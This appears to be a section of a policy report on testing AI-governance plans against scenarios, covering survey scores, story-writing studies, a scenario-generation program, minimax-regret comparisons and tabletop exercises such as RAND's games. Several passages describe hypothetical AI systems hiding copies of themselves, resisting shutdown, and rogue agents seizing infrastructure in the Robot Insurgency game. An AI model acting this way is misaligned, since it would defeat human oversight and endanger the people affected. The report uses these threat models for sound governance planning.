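This procedure's weakness is that two things with similar ratings needn't belong in the same story. A flood and a bank failure might be equally likely and equally damaging, but neither leads to the other. Kilian and colleagues report that the program sorted the states from the lowest scores to the highest, so their futures run broadly from mild to severe. A planner who wants scenarios about four different kinds of trouble may instead get four that differ mainly in severity.

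The survey raised a danger that the illustrative scenarios lack, one that arises only when AI systems interact. Respondents gave an ecology of many interacting systems a likelihood score of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for AGI. People who fear extinction more often describe a single system that becomes more capable than its makers. A plan to inspect systems one at a time could miss the danger from interaction.

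These scores are not probabilities, since the three options for when advanced AI arrives (within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or later) scored 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. The scores also date from 2022, so they are now mainly a record of what people expected then.

### Do different people write different futures?

Building scenarios from discourses only makes sense if people with different outlooks imagine different futures. The best available evidence is indirect, because it compares people by occupation and concerns AI in the news, not advanced AI. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked three groups of EU residents to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, could harm the news environment in five years' time. The groups were news consumers, technology developers and content creators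 such as journalists and copywriters.

The researchers collected 156 stories, 52 each from consumers, creators and developers. They removed 20 that were off the subject and 17 that showed at least two of four signs that a chatbot might have written them, such as taking less than 20 minutes. This left 119 stories, 35 from consumers, 41 from creators and 43 from developers. Two of the researchers independently coded 30 stories and agreed on a list of themes. One of them then coded the rest, and the whole team discussed the results. They found ten themes containing 50 specific harms.

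The groups emphasised different harms. Consumers wrote most about addiction, distress and not knowing what to believe. Creators described the decline of journalism in the greatest detail, and developers were more likely than others to raise security and propose technical fixes. But every group worried about jobs, politics, legal rights, education and social division, and falling media quality appeared in nearly every story. Nobody mentioned AI's environmental harms, although experts often do, so including more kinds of people in an exercise doesn't guarantee that it will cover every harm.

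Part of the difference came from the instructions, which required consumers to make their main character a news consumer, creators a creator and developers a developer. A story about a news consumer will naturally describe what happens to news consumers, whoever writes it. The researchers added this rule because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. They also asked everyone for harms, so we can't tell from the study whether the groups hope for different things. This seems to matter, because hopes supplied much of the variety in the illustrative scenarios.

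Kieslich and colleagues also asked whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change each writer's story. The most common answer in every group was that it would be highly effective. Eleven creators thought it would achieve nothing, compared with seven developers and five consumers. Professional experience might explain the difference, but a gap of a few people is weak evidence.

The study modestly supports the idea that people's positions affect the futures they imagine. It suggests that they notice different consequences of broadly similar events, but it gives no reason to expect three groups to produce three separate worlds. The differences are still useful to a planner, because a consequence that only journalists foresee may be the one that makes a law fail. A better test would let people choose their own characters, ask each person for a hope and a fear, and group them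 by their beliefs about AI instead of their jobs.

### Counting outcomes by computer

A computer can check a set of scenarios for duplicates if the analyst first specifies what counts as a difference. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that does this while generating the scenarios. The analyst lists the actors, what each wants, the events that can occur, and the drivers, which are the variables that distinguish one future from another. She also limits the number of events in a story. The program then returns one story for each combination of driver values that a plausible chain of events can reach within that limit.

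Their rule is that no two scenarios may end with the same values on the drivers. For example, if the drivers are whether an oil cartel holds together and whether its region is at war, a story in which war comes before the cartel splits counts as the same scenario as one in which war comes after the split. Cross-impact balances, another formal method, check whether the parts of a future are consistent with each other, but they don't supply the chain of events that leads to that future.

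Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on wars between six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. Limited to five events, the program returned eight combinations. Together these included all three wars that the researchers count in the following five years (Russia with Ukraine, Iran with Israel, and Iran with the United States) and two that didn't happen. The researchers built the model after these wars had begun and present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test.

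A small budget of events per scenario favours short stories. In a second case, about shipping through the Suez Canal, no factory stopped in any of the program's scenarios, although several European factories stopped in January 2024 for lack of parts. A stoppage first required a disruption, three late deliveries and two draws on the manufacturer's stock, which already exceeded the budget. The same budget could exclude Loss of control, which takes at least six events to get from a new market to a failed shutdown.

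The program also discards any scenario that ends as the organisation already expects, on the grounds that a scenario should challenge its readers. This seems a mistake when testing a governance plan, because a law has to work in an ordinary year as well as in a war.

The four illustrative scenarios would pass the program's test for duplicates because no two have the same code. A copy of Entrenched harm with one variable changed would also pass, since the test counts distinct outcomes and ignores the distance between them. Abdelwahed and colleagues mention older planning programs that require a minimum distance between every pair. With a minimum distance of three, the analyst could keep Rapid abundance and only one of the other three scenarios, which would discard too much. It is better to use a minimum to flag similar pairs, then check whether any plan would fare differently in the two scenarios.

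The rule also merges stories that reach the same outcome by different routes, which is a bigger problem for governance. If the only driver were whether hospitals can order medicine, the program would treat a government shutdown and an act of sabotage as one scenario and return whichever it found first. Whether a law against sabotage passed the test would then depend on chance. The analyst can prevent this by making the cause of the failure a driver too, so that the program returns a story for each cause.

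## How is a governance plan tested against such scenarios?

To test a governance plan, an analyst lists the conditions it depends on, then looks for the one that would fail first in each scenario. To continue the running illustration, suppose that a government proposes national licensing with embedded evaluators. A company would need a licence to train any AI model using more than a set amount of computing power. Government evaluators would work inside the company, examine its systems and advise on whether it should keep the licence. The plan, its weaknesses and its scores are illustrative.

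### The procedure

1. Separate the plan's levers from its assumptions. A lever is something the government can change, such as the licensing threshold or the number of evaluators. An assumption is something outside its control that must be true for the levers to work. The same item can be either, as Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, points out, because what one actor has to accept another may be able to change. The United States could negotiate a treaty on AI, while a small country can only hope for one.
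2. Place the plan in each scenario from the date it would take effect, and work forward year by year. It is tempting to test the plan against one variable at a time. Katzke describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield did this because their variables allowed 486 combinations. The shortcut misses combined effects. Evaluators might cope with 40 developers, or with secretive ones, but not with 40 secretive developers.
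3. Find the first assumption that breaks. Later failures often follow from it, and it is the one the government has least time to prepare for.
4. Record who would resist the plan and who would reinterpret it. People resist by suing, moving abroad or ignoring the rules. People who reinterpret a plan go along with it but use it for a purpose of their own. Townend and colleagues warn that no single group controls a public narrative, and that others can hijack it.
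5. Revise the plan and run it through the scenarios again.
6. Choose signposts, which are observable events that suggest the world is moving towards one scenario rather than another.

The table shows the first pass for the licensing plan.

| Scenario | First assumption to break | Who resists or reinterprets | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The government can hire people who know how to test AI (breaks by 2030) | Companies hire the evaluators away | Match company salaries and start training evaluators in 2027 |
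| Rapid abundance | There are few enough developers to inspect (breaks by 2031) | Large companies support licensing because it keeps out small rivals | Offer small developers a quick standard licence |
| Entrenched harm | Harmful systems need a lot of computing power (breaks at once) | Ministries treat a licence as proof that software is fair | License any software that decides on benefits, visas or jobs |
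| State race | Evaluators can enter the laboratories (breaks in 2028) | Generals use the evaluators to speed up deployment | Give evaluators security clearance and a legal right of access |

A revision often exposes another weakness. In Loss of control, well-paid evaluators might find the hidden copies in 2031, three years earlier than in the first pass. The government could then withdraw the companies' licences, but hospitals would still struggle to order medicine without AI. The next revision therefore has hospitals and other essential services practise working without AI for two days a year.

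A useful signpost appears in one scenario and not in the others. A sharp fall in the price of legal advice would be a poor choice, because advanced AI could cause it in several scenarios. The number of companies selling advanced AI is better, since it reaches about 40 in Rapid abundance and stays at three in Loss of control. The signpost must also appear early enough for people to respond. A warning one year ahead is of little use if an evaluator needs two years of training. Each signpost therefore needs a threshold and an agreed response. For example, the standard licence could take effect once ten companies sell advanced AI.

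### When people reject the plan's account of the problem

Scenarios built from discourses can reveal a kind of failure that technical analysis tends to miss, in which the people who must obey a plan reject its account of the problem. Better drafting could fix a technical weakness, such as the computing threshold that misses benefits software, but it would not win over an accelerationist engineer who thinks the evaluator at the next desk is delaying a cure. That engineer might answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything more.

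A real proposal met this kind of rejection in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown". According to Semafor, accelerationists dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. If that is their objection, more reliable chip monitoring won't persuade them.

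A reader commenting on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, raised a different difficulty. The plan seems to require political leaders to see AI and rivalry with China as a single issue by 2028, but a politician may see them as separate. Such a politician might not object to inspecting data centres, but she wouldn't see why a problem with AI calls for a treaty with China.

People often obey laws whose purpose they reject, as many taxpayers do. Rejecting a plan's purpose therefore matters most where the plan depends on willing help. Voluntary self-assessment depends entirely on such help, and licensing does in part. A licensing evaluator learns a great deal from what engineers choose to mention. An international limit needs the continuing consent of governments, any of which could withdraw.

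### Testing the plan at each layer

The four layers of causal layered analysis help an analyst find out where people would reject a plan. Sitra (2024), Finland's innovation fund, publishes a worksheet with questions for each layer, which users answer once for the present and once for an alternative future. An analyst who asks similar questions about the licensing plan in Entrenched harm might get the following answers.

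- **Litany.** The headline would be "All benefits software now licensed", and ministers would claim success. The seamstress who lost her home would still wait 14 months for an answer. The government therefore needs to publish waiting times and wrongful refusals as well as the number of licences.
- **System.** The plan puts evaluators inside the suppliers, but people whom the software rejects still have nowhere to appeal. An evaluator who finds the fault may help next year's applicants without helping the seamstress.
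- **Worldview.** Evaluators might think that a system is safe if it does nothing dangerous, while applicants want it to treat them fairly. The two groups could accept the same test results and disagree about whether the system had passed.
- **Myth or metaphor.** Applicants already think of the state as a form with no box for them. To them, a licence is one more form, which strangers have filled in on their behalf. They might trust the process more if they helped to choose the tests.

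The first two answers concern the plan's design, and a competent critic could find them without using the layers. The last two are harder to find without the layers but more speculative, because the analyst is guessing what evaluators and applicants think. It would be better to ask the evaluators and applicants, or at least to have other people argue their case.

### Playing the plan as a game

In a causal layered analysis game, players take on roles and argue about a future. Inayatullah's original version has four groups, one for each layer, which respond to one another in turn. It dates from a 2003 workshop for Australia's agriculture department.

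*Gaming, Ways of Knowing, and Futures* (Inayatullah, 2017) describes a game about how many Indigenous nurses and doctors the health system would need. When somebody introduced a future with an Aboriginal prime minister, the players stopped forecasting staff numbers and began to discuss power and whether Indigenous people felt safe in hospitals. Health officials were surprised, because they had thought of the issue as workforce planning. A recruitment plan that met every target could still have failed if Indigenous staff did not want to work in those hospitals.

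The best-documented version is about energy. Heinonen, Minkkinen and colleagues ran a three-hour game at a futures conference in Finland in June 2015, described in *Testing Transformative Energy Scenarios through Causal Layered Analysis Gaming* (2017). They had already drafted four scenarios for 2050, each with radical social change and a shift towards renewable energy. Each group of up to seven players took one scenario and worked through the layers in order.

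For the litany layer, players read the front page of a newspaper from 2050. For the system layer, they wrote down political, economic, social, technological, ecological and cultural causes that could have produced this future, and chose the most important of each kind. For the worldview layer, each player invented a role or chose one from a set of cards, which included people who would do well in the scenario and others who would do badly. Players wrote down their character's motivations, threats, best ally and worst enemy. A "Deep Ecologist", for instance, feared short-term profits, counted artists as allies and named the employee of a multinational corporation as an enemy. Finally, each player invented a metaphor for the scenario from their character's point of view.

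The metaphors revealed a conflict in Radical Startups, a scenario in which small companies with strong values solve environmental problems. An investor called this world "a lottery, where few win but all are hopeful". The players in the roles of marginalised people described themselves as outside, looking in through a hidden glass barrier. Heinonen and colleagues point out that the two images are incompatible, since everyone should be able to enter a fair lottery. They also mapped allies and enemies, and found "mismatches", where one character saw another as an ally but was not seen as one in return.

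Mismatches would help test the licensing plan. Suppose the evaluator lists the company's engineer as an ally, while the engineer lists the evaluator as an enemy. The evaluator is then counting on information that the engineer doesn't intend to give. To test the plan, the organisers would announce it after the worldview stage and ask each character whether they would comply with it, evade it or use it for something else. The organisers should also assign the roles, because players who choose their own can avoid the views they find hardest to defend. A regulator who has to play an AI company's lawyer may find loopholes that she would not have looked for in her own plan.

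The energy game gives only limited support for using games this way. It tested scenarios, not a policy, most of the players came from outside the energy industry, and Heinonen and colleagues did not measure what anyone learned. Two groups played the same scenario and began similarly but reached rather different results. A single game therefore cannot establish how people would respond, but it may suggest a response nobody had considered.

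Inayatullah makes the stronger claim that games reveal views people hide even from themselves, and that these views can later undermine a plan. At one Australian city council, the official vision was "inclusive ageing", but in the game participants performed songs and skits that portrayed old people as a burden. He concludes that they did not like old people, but they may also have portrayed them that way to make their colleagues laugh. He had better evidence from a rural health project, where players said they had learned from the game that their plans would fail because they did not trust one another. The health director then funded projects to build trust.

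### Writing one story in which the plan succeeds

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 blog post, the AI Futures Project proposes a different test. Anyone with a proposal has to write one plausible story in which it makes the world better. As they write, they have to keep asking what happens next and whether each actor is doing what best serves its interests. If they can't write such a story without relying on implausible luck, the proposal has a serious problem.

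For example, officials who compare AI with earlier kinds of automation often propose retraining. To write the story, they would have to say which jobs displaced office workers move into, whether there are enough of them, and how soon AI researchers build robots that can do those jobs too. The group found a gap in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, but realised that neither could check the other's compliance because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology.

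The resulting plan also shows how specific such a story can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the writing, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. China or the United States might use the remaining 1.5% to train a dangerous system in secret. The group calculates that secret training would take more than a decade to give either side a decisive advantage, so the agreement must achieve its purpose within that time. Critics can dispute either estimate much more easily than a general call for cooperation.

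In scenario scrutiny, the writer of a success story shows that the plan has at least one believable route to its goal, while a stress tester looks for conditions in which the plan fails. A plan can easily pass the first test and fail the second. In the 2040 story, the writers chose to make American leaders wise, although other countries still follow their own interests. This is reasonable in a story about how a plan could succeed. A stress tester would start by assuming that American leaders are foolish, divided, or replaced at the next election.

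The AI Futures Project accepts that a success story is not enough. It compares the story to a blueprint that a builder must submit to win a contract but that doesn't guarantee the contract. It warns that people find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, so writers may become attached to their own story. It recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

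The choice of scenario can change how a plan is judged, even when the writer is careful. The group argues that making AI companies liable for harm would do little in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, where the leading company must either keep using a system it doesn't trust or give up a two-month lead over a Chinese rival. But the group concedes that liability might work if the main danger were misuse and if courts survived long enough to punish the companies. People who expect a loss of control would therefore judge the same law differently from people who expect misuse.

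A reader of the post objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a writer who assumes governments pursue their interests will misjudge them. Discourses partly address this objection because they describe what people believe their interests are, rightly or wrongly, as with the generals who cut safety testing in State race.

Writing the success story first makes sense because even one page can show that a plan has no believable route to its goal. Only plans that pass this check need the longer test against several scenarios.

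### Choosing between plans without probabilities

A stress test can improve one plan, but a government may have to choose between several that fail in different futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for this problem, notably in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They look for a plan that performs acceptably across many futures rather than the best plan for the most likely future.

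Analysts usually begin by running a plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and then look for what the failures have in common. With a licensing plan, for example, they might find that nearly all the failures occur when more than 20 companies can train advanced AI. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and compare it with other plans. They consider probabilities last, when they know which ones matter, and ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

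A common way to compare plans is by regret, which measures how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan for that scenario. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951, and it can be used without knowing the probability of each scenario. The government finds each plan's largest regret across the scenarios, then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

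Suppose officials have revised the licensing plan and now compare it with two others. Under voluntary self-assessment, companies test their own systems and publish the results. Under a verified international limit, countries cap the size of training runs and inspect one another's data centres. The officials score each plan from 0 to 10 in each scenario. The table gives these invented scores, with regrets in brackets.

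| Plan | Loss of control | Rapid abundance | Entrenched harm | State race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-assessment | 1 (8) | 8 (0) | 2 (4) | 3 (1) | 8 |
| National licensing | 6 (3) | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 4 (0) | 3 |
| Verified international limit | 9 (0) | 3 (5) | 4 (2) | 2 (2) | 5 |

In Loss of control, for example, the best score is 9, so licensing has a regret of 9 − 6 = 3. The international limit does badly in Rapid abundance because it delays new drugs that would have been safe, and in State race because neither power admits inspectors. Licensing has the smallest maximum regret, so the government chooses it.

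Now suppose that the analyst never consulted accelerationists and so never wrote Rapid abundance. The other scores stay the same. Voluntary self-assessment still has a largest regret of 8 and licensing still has 3, but the largest regret for the international limit falls from 5 to 2. The government now chooses the international limit instead of licensing because the analyst left out one discourse, even though there is no new evidence and nobody has changed their mind about how any plan would perform.

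This depends partly on the rule. If the government went by the average score, it would choose licensing with or without Rapid abundance, although dropping that scenario would shrink licensing's lead over the international limit from 1 point to a third of a point. It would also choose licensing both times if it compared only the plans' worst scores. Minimax regret is unusually sensitive to which scenarios and plans are included. If the officials drop voluntary self-assessment, which nobody intends to adopt, the best score in Rapid abundance falls from 8 to 6, and licensing and the international limit then tie with a largest regret of 3 each.

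The officials can also ask how likely Loss of control would have to be to change their minds. The international limit beats licensing only in that scenario, by 3 points. Licensing wins in the others by 3, 2 and 2 points. The limit therefore has the higher expected score only if the probability of Loss of control is above a threshold between 40% and 50%, depending on how likely the other three scenarios are. Officials who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above the threshold.

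### Bland plans and easy scenarios

One objection to seeking robustness is that it favours bland plans. Hiring more experts, for example, would do some good in any future, but it would not stop AI systems from hiding copies of themselves. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) judged more than 40 policy options for Europe against its five scenarios and kept 20. It says it preferred robust and politically feasible measures to those that suit only one scenario. One of the measures it considers most urgent is unifying Europe's capital markets, which would help many industries besides AI. This is hardly timid, since CFG rates it as very difficult and politically unpromising. But a measure that is vital in one future and useless in the other four would have had little chance of selection.

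The remedy is an adaptive plan, in which the government adopts core measures now and prepares stronger ones to use only if a signpost appears. For example, the government could adopt licensing while negotiating an international limit that takes effect if evaluators find hidden copies. Suppose this combined plan scores 8 in Loss of control, slightly below the limit alone because the limit starts later, and the same as licensing in the other scenarios. Its largest regret is 2 with Rapid abundance in the set and 1 without it. In both cases this is lower than for the other three plans, so the choice of plan no longer depends on whether the scenario builders consulted the accelerationists.

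The combined plan works only if the signpost is reliable. If a false alarm triggered the limit in Rapid abundance, the score there could drop to 3, and the largest regret would rise to 5. The limit must also be ready when the signpost appears, but rival governments may not agree to negotiate about a danger they have not yet seen. The government should set a minimum score for every scenario, so that "acceptable" has a definite meaning. With a minimum of 5, even the combined plan would fail in State race, and officials would have to keep working on it.

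The other objection is that a plan's author may choose scenarios that suit it, even without being dishonest. A supporter of the international limit may leave out Rapid abundance because she finds it far-fetched, and so remove the only scenario that counts decisively against her plan.

The simplest safeguard is to have people other than the planners write the scenarios, before they have seen the plan. A government can also use a published set. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) offers British policymakers five scenarios, which could not have been tailored to a plan that came later. But a general set may not test the assumption a particular plan depends on, such as evaluators' access to laboratories, so the testers should add at least one scenario in which that assumption fails.

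The people testing a plan could invite its opponents to write the scenario. Accelerationists would know best how a licensing system might delay a useful drug, and critics would know how a ministry might use a licence to deflect complaints. Opponents may be tempted to write a future so disastrous that no plan could survive it, so they, like every other scenario writer, should state a motive and means for each important event.

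Finally, the testers should report the verdict again with each scenario left out in turn. In the example with the original three plans, the government still chooses licensing if Loss of control, Entrenched harm or State race is removed, but not if Rapid abundance is. Readers who disagree with the choice then know to argue about whether Rapid abundance is plausible, and whether the international limit would really score as low as 3 in it.

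## What have scenario tests of AI governance found?

Researchers who have put officials and experts through imagined AI crises mostly report that governments would lack the staff, information and agreed plans to respond. The scenarios in these exercises came from lists of variables or from game designers, so the findings are not evidence for building scenarios from discourses. Most of the exercises asked participants what they would do in a difficult future rather than testing a finished plan, so the results are largely things the participants wished they had.

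### A workshop for Canadian officials

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss how AI could affect national security by 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) combines five rates of progress, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five of these, favouring extreme futures because they are harder to handle and people tend to neglect them. The last three scenarios involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks.

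- In AI Stall, AI barely improves after 2026 but spreads almost everywhere.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI beats people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from matching them at all the rest.
- In Hypercompetition, two or more companies or states each control an ASI.
- In Hyperpower, only one does.
- In Rogue ASI, nobody can control it.

Participants discussed the dangers of each future and suggested responses. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted possible policies into two groups. "No regrets" actions would help in most or all of the futures. They include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping archives that would survive an internet shutdown. "Necessary bets", such as an international ability to stop anyone from creating an ASI, matter mainly in one future. The sorting is a preliminary judgement, since nobody scored each policy in each scenario.

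Governments would normally carry out the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that they may need to carry out both as soon as possible, because the stakes are so high and the costs relatively modest. But some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall, they suggest removing regulations that slow the adoption of AI, and for Precarious Precipice, joint international limits on adoption. A government could prepare both measures but could hardly carry out both fully.

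One version of the Hyperpower scenario gave the only ASI to the United States and another gave it to China, with the three variables unchanged. Participants discussing American control thought an ASI might solve many of the world's problems, but feared that an adversary would start a nuclear war to stop it. Those discussing Chinese control named no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

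Several participants said the United States was Canada's ally and shared its values. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed, some answered that Canada should hope to be on America's good side. The discourse of national competition therefore strongly affected what people noticed, even though the workshop's scenarios came from variables rather than discourses. An organiser who had started from discourses might have asked someone to argue the case of the Chinese government, or of a Canadian who distrusts Washington.

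### RAND's crisis games

The RAND Corporation runs a series of two-hour games called Infinite Potential. Its researchers write each crisis in advance, and players usually act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of one game, which began in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

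In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories.

Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare to defend Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which they could not ask for while preparing to fight China.

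Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to identify attackers quickly. The game almost guaranteed this finding, because its designers withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to discuss it. The more informative finding is that the responses to the three possible attackers were incompatible. A planner might have written a sensible plan for each without noticing that actions in the first days of one plan would ruin another.

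The players also looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. But they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down some machines without shutting down all of them. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and switching off infected systems, and said the United States had none. AI companies had much of the expertise the players needed.

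RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had and what they meant by AGI. Two officials who agree to "prepare for AGI" could therefore be planning for different technologies and timelines.

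European players' main difficulty was getting others to cooperate in time. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that governments needed international help but negotiated too slowly to get it during the crisis. The governments also knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and purchasing contracts to get more information. This might work well for a ministry that buys a company's systems, but much less well for a small country that buys almost nothing from it.

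Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a discussion page about RAND's report, describes another game, in which players acted as leaders of businesses and civil-society groups rather than as government officials. In RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) use five tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to examine what such leaders could do when governments are unlikely to manage the risks in time.

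They recommend that leading developers keep a separate risk team with a formal way to raise the alarm. Insurers, investors and large customers could favour developers that manage risks well, and employers and unions could prepare for job losses. Smaller firms could start by listing the AI they use and making sure a person can override it in important decisions. Support for these practical suggestions comes from the interviews and earlier research as well as the games.

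RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND researchers have run hundreds of these simulations. Rich Girven, who works on the series, has promised a synthesis across the scenarios. It could show which requests players make only in a particular crisis. Players facing a cyberattack will naturally ask for better cyber analysis, so a request would be more persuasive if players also made it during a pandemic or a change in the balance of power.

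### A game with more freedom

Intelligence Rising is a role-play in which players act for governments and AI companies, so the future it depicts depends partly on their moves. It grew out of a review of methods by Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. He argues that novels and films favour extreme futures and robots with bodies because they have to entertain. He also argues that experts' predictions usually turn out badly, and that surveys show what people believe but not why. He considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, provided that they are realistic, combine several fields and use data.

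The game's facilitators report from 43 games over four years that races to develop AI are destabilising, and that players repeatedly reach international agreements and then struggle to maintain them. This is a much longer record than a single workshop can provide. Unlike a fixed crisis, the game also shows how an agreement holds up as its members' interests change.

However, the results show only what happens under one set of rules. If the rules reward whoever develops advanced AI first, players will tend to race, so the number of races is weak evidence of how often real governments would do so. Players also know the game will end by the evening, so they can take risks that would frighten a minister. The patterns are most useful as a source of questions for a treaty's drafters, such as what each member would do when it thought it was about to take the lead.

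### Lessons from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its five scenarios from variables and looked for lessons that applied across them. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* recommends more technical experts throughout government, faster ways to revise policy, and scenario exercises with specific numerical projections. It notes that the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, while the technology kept changing. The Act also leaves out much of what happens in the scenarios, including military uses and job losses.

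CFG could have noticed the Act's slow progress without writing any scenarios. The scenarios add the claim that such delays would matter even if AI improved gradually, because existing systems could change work, education and politics once enough people used them. This claim is plausible, but CFG's team discarded combinations it considered irrelevant, and a future in which little changes would be an obvious one to discard.

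CFG also warns that international cooperation may become possible only after a serious incident. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the people inside are training a harmless language model or a military system. Governments that don't trust each other therefore have little reason to believe each other's promises about AI.

### What the exercises agree on

Several exercises point to slow institutions, a shortage of experts in government and dependence on AI companies for information. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers read one another's work (Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both CFG's scenarios and RAND's research) and many of the participants belong to the same small security and AI policy community. A competent critic could also have predicted that governments would be slow without running a scenario exercise.

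The games provide a stronger case for agreeing on actions in advance. To disconnect a power station from the internet, officials need legal authority, the owner's cooperation and staff who can run the station by hand. Arranging any of these could take months, but the crisis in Robot Insurgency lasts about a week. Players in two of its four runs also worried about the effects on security and civil rights if the government could switch off privately owned machines. A parliament could debate limits on that authority before a crisis, but would have little time to do so during an attack.

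Agreed actions also need signposts that show when to take them. In Ottawa, one participant asked which objective measures and milestones governments should watch, and others wanted a response for each threshold. Participants did not settle on any numbers, which officials would find the hardest part to agree on.

Some advice depends heavily on the scenario. The table compares three measures from the Canadian exercise with dangers found elsewhere in the same set.

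| Measure | Future that supports it | Future that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove rules that slow the adoption of AI | AI Stall, where countries gain mainly by using existing systems | Precarious Precipice, where people lose the skills to work without AI |
| Spread control of the strongest systems among more organisations | Hyperpower, where one owner could dominate everyone else | AI Stall, where criminals and terrorists benefit from widely available AI |
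| Put an ASI under joint international control | Hyperpower, where rival powers could restrain one another | Rogue ASI, where no organisation can control it |

The second row relates to one participant's closing remark that the riskiest futures were those with ASI in the fewest hands. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also want to limit the spread of systems that could help people make biological weapons. Both recommendations make sense if "more hands" means several accountable institutions rather than anyone with a computer. A short list of conclusions can easily lose that distinction, and someone who heard only the remark might support publishing the strongest AI models for anyone to use.

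### Could rival camps agree on what must come first?

People who disagree about the future might still agree on what any good future requires. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two prerequisites. People must be able to live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and relations between rival powers must remain stable enough for anyone to build such a world. The two depend on each other, since a country that fears an attack is unlikely to slow down to consider how much to automate.

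Predd and colleagues present an argument that they did not test by having rival camps negotiate. The four discourses in the running illustration suggest where such a negotiation would be difficult. People who fear extinction could accept the first prerequisite only if keeping control included the power to stop superintelligent AI from being built. Accelerationists want people to be free, but might see a global security system as one more reason for officials to delay inventions. Critics of present harms would ask which people keep control, because a minister may have plenty while a benefits applicant has none. People who think in terms of national competition also want stability, but many would say it comes from their own country's lead.

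The prerequisites are therefore broad enough for most camps to accept, but partly because each camp can interpret them differently. The agreement is still useful, because officials who think war between AI powers would be a disaster can start discussing emergency telephone lines even if they disagree about whether ASI is possible.

The camps may find it easier to agree on a specific measure, each for its own reasons. Participants in Ottawa suggested a system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation safety. People who fear extinction could use it to learn about hidden copies of AI systems, critics about wrongful refusals of benefits, and security officials about sabotage. Accelerationists might dislike the paperwork but prefer it to licensing. The camps would still argue over what counts as an incident. A plane crash obviously does, but a seamstress's 14-month wait for an answer would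 count only if somebody had insisted on including it.

### Did any exercise change a decision?

None of these accounts documents an exercise that changed a law, a budget or a company's policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list many recommendations but describe no Canadian decision that followed from them. In Smith and colleagues' method, notetakers record which abilities and plans the players want, and analysts compile the results. Finding out whether an agency later paid for any of those abilities or plans would require a separate study.

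An exercise may have had effects that nobody published. For example, an official who had played Robot Insurgency might later rewrite an emergency plan, which her department would probably keep secret. But outsiders would also see no new plan if the exercise had changed nothing, so the secrecy is not evidence that it worked.

The available evidence is about what participants valued. Several people in Ottawa said it was the first time anyone had brought such different groups together to discuss these subjects, and hoped the discussions would continue. One observed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". These remarks suggest that people found the day worthwhile, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind, remembered the lesson a year later or had the authority to act on it.

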